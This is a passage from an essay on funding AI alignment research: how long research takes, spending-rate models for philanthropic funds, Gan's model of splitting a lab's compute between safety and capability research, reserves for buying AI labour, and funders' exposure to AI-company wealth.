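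Two American government studies in the 1960s disagreed about how much basic research contributes to innovation because one looked further back than the other. Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back about two decades and attributed only 0.3% of the key advances to basic research with no particular use in mind. TRACES followed five civilian innovations further back and classed about 70% of the key events as research without a practical mission, most of it done 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Both studies started from successes, which makes research look more reliable than it is.

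Alignment's lags of roughly five to 11 years look shorter than the medical ones. A new training method doesn't need clinical trials, and companies can put it into a product within months. The comparison is also skewed in alignment's favor, because the field is too young to have produced a success that took 24 years.

Firms can usually shorten a project if they pay enough. In 1989, Samuel Graves reviewed the research on industrial development and reported that cutting the time by 1% typically raises the cost by 1–2%. Costs rise because people start later steps before they know the results of earlier ones, and then have to redo some of the work. If the same rate held for large cuts, halving the time would multiply the cost by two to four.

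If a funder could halve the theory programme from eight years to four on those terms, the programme's survival probability at a hazard of 20% a year would rise from 0.17 to 0.41, a factor of 2.4. That gain would justify doubling the budget but not quadrupling it. At the lower hazard, the probability would rise only from 0.70 to 0.84, so the funder would do better to spend the extra money on another project of similar quality. However, Graves's figures mostly describe engineering and may not apply to mathematical problems that have to be solved in sequence.

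Crash programmes suggest how far money and effort can speed up research. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, spent about $2 billion, and tested a bomb less than three years later. It pursued several ways of making the fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. In 2020 companies took about 11 months to get from the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus to an authorised vaccine, while the previous record was about four years, for mumps. The American government alone spent more than $10 billion. But the RNA vaccines relied on a way to stop injected RNA from causing inflammation, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005.

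When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. The research was valuable, but the campaign began without discoveries it needed, and funding could not determine when they would be made.

People can often rush development once the main ideas exist, so the claim that long-term work cannot be rushed at the end is too strong as a general rule. For the mathematician's programme, this is a reason to start on the early conceptual problems soon, because there is more room to hurry the later work of turning a finished theory into a training method.

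### Delays at machine speed

All these lags come from research that people did at human speed, and AI is already speeding up some work of this kind. How much AI shortens a lag depends on what caused it. Suppose each of the theory's two-year problems consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of waiting for training runs and for other people to check the results. AI that thinks 20 times as fast reduces the 18 months to less than one, but each problem still takes about seven months. The four problems together then take more than two years, instead of the 4.8 months they would take if the waiting also became 20 times shorter.

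Some delays are harder to remove. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, much of which involves collecting data about very slow changes in living people. Alignment has few delays of that kind, although experiments on how people judge debates or respond to persuasion can go only as fast as their participants.

The most common delay in past alignment research was the wait for more capable models, which held up learning from preferences and experiments on debate and on deceptive models. Faster AI progress would shorten this wait as well as the time left before transformative AI, so a funder who assumes past delays would be just as long under a new, earlier deadline will be too pessimistic about such projects. For example, if progress after 2017 had been twice as fast, the three-year wait for something like GPT-3 would have lasted 18 months.

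## When funders should spend

If no funder pays for the mathematician's work in 2027, that year of research never happens. But a funder can invest the money it doesn't spend this year and use it in 2030. So besides choosing projects and deciding whether to delay each one, a funder needs to set a spending rate for its whole fund.

### Labour that nobody can store

In his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord identified three kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course setting means choosing the direction of a field, which is easier before people have built careers and organisations around one. Self-improvement means acquiring skills, which people can use for more years if they learn them early. Growth means bringing in more people and money. Ord wanted more of all three over the following decade, with more of the research on specific risks coming later.

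That decade ended in 2024, and all three kinds of work lose value as the deadline approaches. If a researcher takes a year off to recruit two others, who then train for a year, the field gives up one year of research. With ten years left, it gains 16 years of research in return. With two and a half years left, it gains one year and only breaks even, and with two years left it gains nothing.

### Spending rates for a fund

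Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper, the source of an early form of the base formula, also deals with when to act. It assumes that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that each extra unit of effort does less good than the one before, and that more people will work on the risk later. If returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the total effort always adds the same benefit, the rule is:

**value of an extra unit = sum, over arrival dates, of the chance of that date ÷ total effort by then**

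Money spent on research helps only if AI arrives after it is spent. In a simple example, AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten, and the field will have spent 100 units by the first date and 1,000 by the second. Dividing the chance of each date by the field's total spending by then, a unit spent now is worth 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0055. A unit spent in year five is worth only 0.0005, because it is too late for the early date. Money saved until year five would have to buy 11 times as much research to be worth saving, or 41 times as much if the chance of early arrival were 80%.

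The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of the opposite policy, patient philanthropy. He assumes that some donors care about future benefits as much as present ones, while most other donors and governments are impatient and spend too soon. A patient donor can then do more good by investing and letting the impatient ones pay for today's needs. For a donor acting alone, the standard model of saving gives this rule:

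**share of the fund to spend each year = *r* − (*r* − *δ*) ÷ *η***

Here *r* is the return on investments and *δ* is the discount rate, which for a patient donor is mainly the yearly risk that the money becomes useless. The last term, *η*, measures how fast the returns to spending diminish. At *η* = 1, doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar, and at *η* = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

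If money for alignment research is worthless once transformative AI arrives, the hazard rate of its arrival adds to *δ*. The table assumes a 5% return and a 0.5% yearly risk of losing the fund for other reasons.

| Chance that AI arrives | Yearly spending rate, *η* = 1 | Yearly spending rate, *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 20% within five years | 5% | 5% |
| 20% a year | 23% | 14% |
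| 60% a year | 92% | 49% |

A funder can therefore be patient in Trammell's sense and still spend very fast. At the lower hazard, the fund spends roughly what it earns. At 60% a year, the highest of the November hazards, only about 42% of the fund would be left after one year with *η* = 1. The argument about impatient donors also weakens, because they take time to run out of money.

A funder who can't choose between the forecasts should again average survival probabilities. With *η* = 1 and even odds on the two hazards used throughout, the best spending rate today is about 8% a year, well below the 14% average of the two separate rates. It is lower because the fund may have to last a long time if AI arrives late. A donor who holds a broad timeline, as Ord recommends, would therefore spend faster than a traditional endowment but keep a good deal in reserve.

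Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model for AI safety in 2022. In their model, spending builds up two stocks, research and influence, and the chance that AI goes well depends on how large both are when it arrives:

**value of a schedule = sum, over arrival dates, of the chance of that date × the chance of success given research and influence by then**

A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest value. The tentative conclusion was that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule was only 5–15% better than spending just the interest. Shorter timelines also favour faster spending here, since a stock that is still growing when AI arrives has done less than it could. But the small gain suggests that a funder with a roughly sensible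 spending rate should worry more about what it buys than about the rate.

### Eighteen months of a lab's compute

These models cover years or decades. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) covers a much shorter period, from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gan models a single AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that can change the split. Compute is more like labour than money because it can't be saved, since a chip that sits idle this month can't do two months of work in the next.

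The danger is a permanent loss of human control. In simplified form, it follows this equation:

**danger per month = (danger from having models at this level + danger from building stronger ones) × e^(−*S*)**

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the danger in every later month. In the baseline, knowledge never goes out of date, so what the company learns in the first month protects it until the end.

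The baseline period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half the compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The regulator can take compute from customers as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that period, or about two months' worth. It can't delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months, a limit that represents the lead over a rival.

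| Plan, with customers giving up the compute | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe, higher case | Chance of catastrophe, lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Front-loaded | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The two cases are less independent than they look, because Gan scales the danger up or down between them and changes nothing else. In both cases, front-loading therefore roughly halves the total danger summed over all months.

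Front-loading here means spending heavily on safety for most of the 18 months and cutting back just before the most dangerous part. In the table's plan, safety's share of compute falls to 5% halfway through the capability gain, around month 15. Gan also tests a simpler plan that gives safety about 26% of compute until the company has made 30% of the capability gain, around month 12, and 5% after that. Both points come late because AI makes research faster and faster.

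There are two main reasons to spend early in this model. Knowledge gained later protects against less of the danger, and compute becomes more valuable to customers as models improve. In the baseline, the second reason is the larger one. At full speed, three quarters of the danger is still ahead at month 15, so on the first count, waiting until then loses only a quarter of the benefit. Over the same months, a given share of compute becomes about four times as valuable to customers. The second reason doesn't apply to a donor, who doesn't take compute from customers, so Gan's result is a weaker argument for early giving than it first appears.

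If safety research becomes productive enough as models improve, the best plan instead gives safety a growing share relative to customers. With Gan's other baseline assumptions unchanged, this requires productivity to rise more than about 3.2-fold over the period, and to be rising fast enough at the time to outweigh the danger already passing. The baseline itself assumes no rise, whereas people who want to hand alignment research to AI are counting on a large one.

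Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each milestone but makes customers wait longer for the finished system. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. Capability research becomes the better source if it takes more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that went to free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64%.

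The main inputs are judgments. The 75% figure and the estimate that much more caution would reduce it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets the 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The front-loaded plan leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe if the pause would reduce the risk only to 50%, and a 43% chance if the pause would reduce it to 30%. Gan assumed many of the other numbers, including the shares of compute at full speed. The decimal places in the results come from solving the model numerically and don't indicate how well anyone knows the risk.

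### Committing before the technology is known

A regulator may have to fix the split before anyone knows how well safety research works, so Gan compares 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive, or half of what researchers learn stops applying to the strongest models. In others, safety research also makes AI more capable, or the danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator picks the constant split whose largest regret across all 13 is smallest. For each possibility, regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is under the chosen split than under the best constant split for that possibility.

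With the 11.5% budget, the penalty for committing early is at most 0.15 points in the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. The budget allows the same amount of safety research in all ten, and in nearly all of them the regulator wants about that much. The penalty rises to as much as 5.9 points when safety research speeds up capabilities. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have fit more safety research within the budget.

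For comparison, front-loading safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points relative to a constant split. A regulator who delayed extra safety research while studying the technology might therefore lose more than it gained. But Gan tests commitment only for constant splits, so the loss from committing to a front-loaded schedule is unknown. A split can also have little regret and still leave catastrophe very likely. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen split has no regret, yet the chance of catastrophe falls only from 98% to 97%.

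This result can help a donor decide how much to spend on safety, but not which projects to fund. More safety research helps in nearly all of Gan's cases, whereas the monitoring tool and the theory are useful in different futures. A donor who commits early to one of them could greatly regret the choice.

### Reserves for AI labour

The best reason to save money is that it may soon buy far more research. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss why donors might buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A donor with a reserve could rent thousands of automated researchers for a few months near handoff, when they would be much better than today's.

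Under Gan's baseline, a donor who waits until month 12 still has about 88% of the full-speed danger ahead. If results came immediately, each dollar would have to buy only 1.1 times as much useful research as at the start to make up for the wait. If AI systems instead needed 4.8 months to produce the theory, as in the earlier example, they would finish around month 17, with about half the danger left. Each dollar would then have to buy about 1.9 times as much as one that paid for a theory finished before the danger began.

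These figures assume that the donor will certainly be able to spend the money. They rise to 2.3 and 3.8 if the chance of that is one in two, and to 11 and 19 if it is one in ten. AI labour could plausibly improve that much in a year or two on problems with a clear score. AI agents already cost far less per hour than human researchers, but donors can buy that labour today, so a reserve is justified only by how much better or cheaper AI labour will be later.

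Several things could stop a donor from using the reserve:

- AI companies may keep their best models for themselves or run short of compute. Anthropic's filing says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it has available.
- The period may be too short. Gan cites forecasts whose medians range from nine to 18 months.
- Many donors may try to buy at once, which would raise the price of compute and leave the best research problems overfunded.
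- Donors may not be able to spend quickly enough. According to Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this job, and together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

A donor can make some of these problems less likely by spending a little now. They could buy compute in advance, negotiate access to restricted models, and pay researchers to write down research questions that AI systems could start on immediately. Resolution's grant already combines human staff with a large budget for AI labour. If a donor holds a reserve without preparing this way, a few busy people will have to arrange everything in the months when AI is changing fastest.

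### Wealth that depends on AI companies

Far more money may soon be available. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and Anthropic has since done so.

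Only part of this money will go to alignment. For example, Anthropic planned to set aside 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion at its May valuation, for the social problems AI may cause. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) reports that the uses include helping people whose jobs AI disrupts, possibly through direct payments. But if even a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, or $33 million to $67 million for each of today's grantmakers.

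Good projects and people to assess them are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, which is spending on growth in Ord's sense. This spending will help only if the new organisations become useful in time. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, is meant to make better use of the people who can judge proposals. Its donors can rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of a grant. They commit nothing in advance, which leaves them free to change their plans but gives applicants with long projects less certainty.

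The new wealth could also disappear. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters said that Claude put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen also asks how exposed safety funders are to such a loss. Much of their money comes from employees of AI companies and from the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen suspects that other major donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily invested in AI too.

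A crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress, so safety funders would lose money in the futures where they have the most time. One of Chen's commenters thought this might be fine, because funding may be worth much less then. Commenters also asked whether Chinese AI would stall too. Chen thought it probably would, but pointed out that a crash at one company could have another cause, such as the government shutting it down in favour of a rival, and that AI might not slow down in that case.

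The commenter's argument is strongest for near-term work. If investors price AI shares fairly, selling them costs nothing on average, but leaves the donor with less money if AI companies thrive and more if they crash. In that case, a donor should keep the shares if a dollar does more good when AI is advancing fast. This would apply to money reserved for AI labour, which the donor needs most when progress is fastest.

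Long-term work needs the opposite. A crash that delayed AI would give the mathematician more time to finish the theory but might remove the money to pay for it. Other donors would be poorer too. If the field's funding fell by 80% and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would do five times as much good, unless slower AI progress reduced the need for research by as much.

The staged programme cost 2 units for the first stage and 8 for the second, and its expected gain was 6.8 if the chance of late arrival was 40%. If the funder kept the 8 units in AI shares and their value fell by 80%, only 1.6 would be left, too little to pay for the second stage. If half of the late-arrival futures involved a crash like that and nobody else could pay, the expected gain would fall to 0.5 × 0.4 × 22 − 2 = 2.4. Holding the second-stage money in government bonds would prevent most of that loss, and the funder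 could still keep its reserve for AI labour in AI shares.
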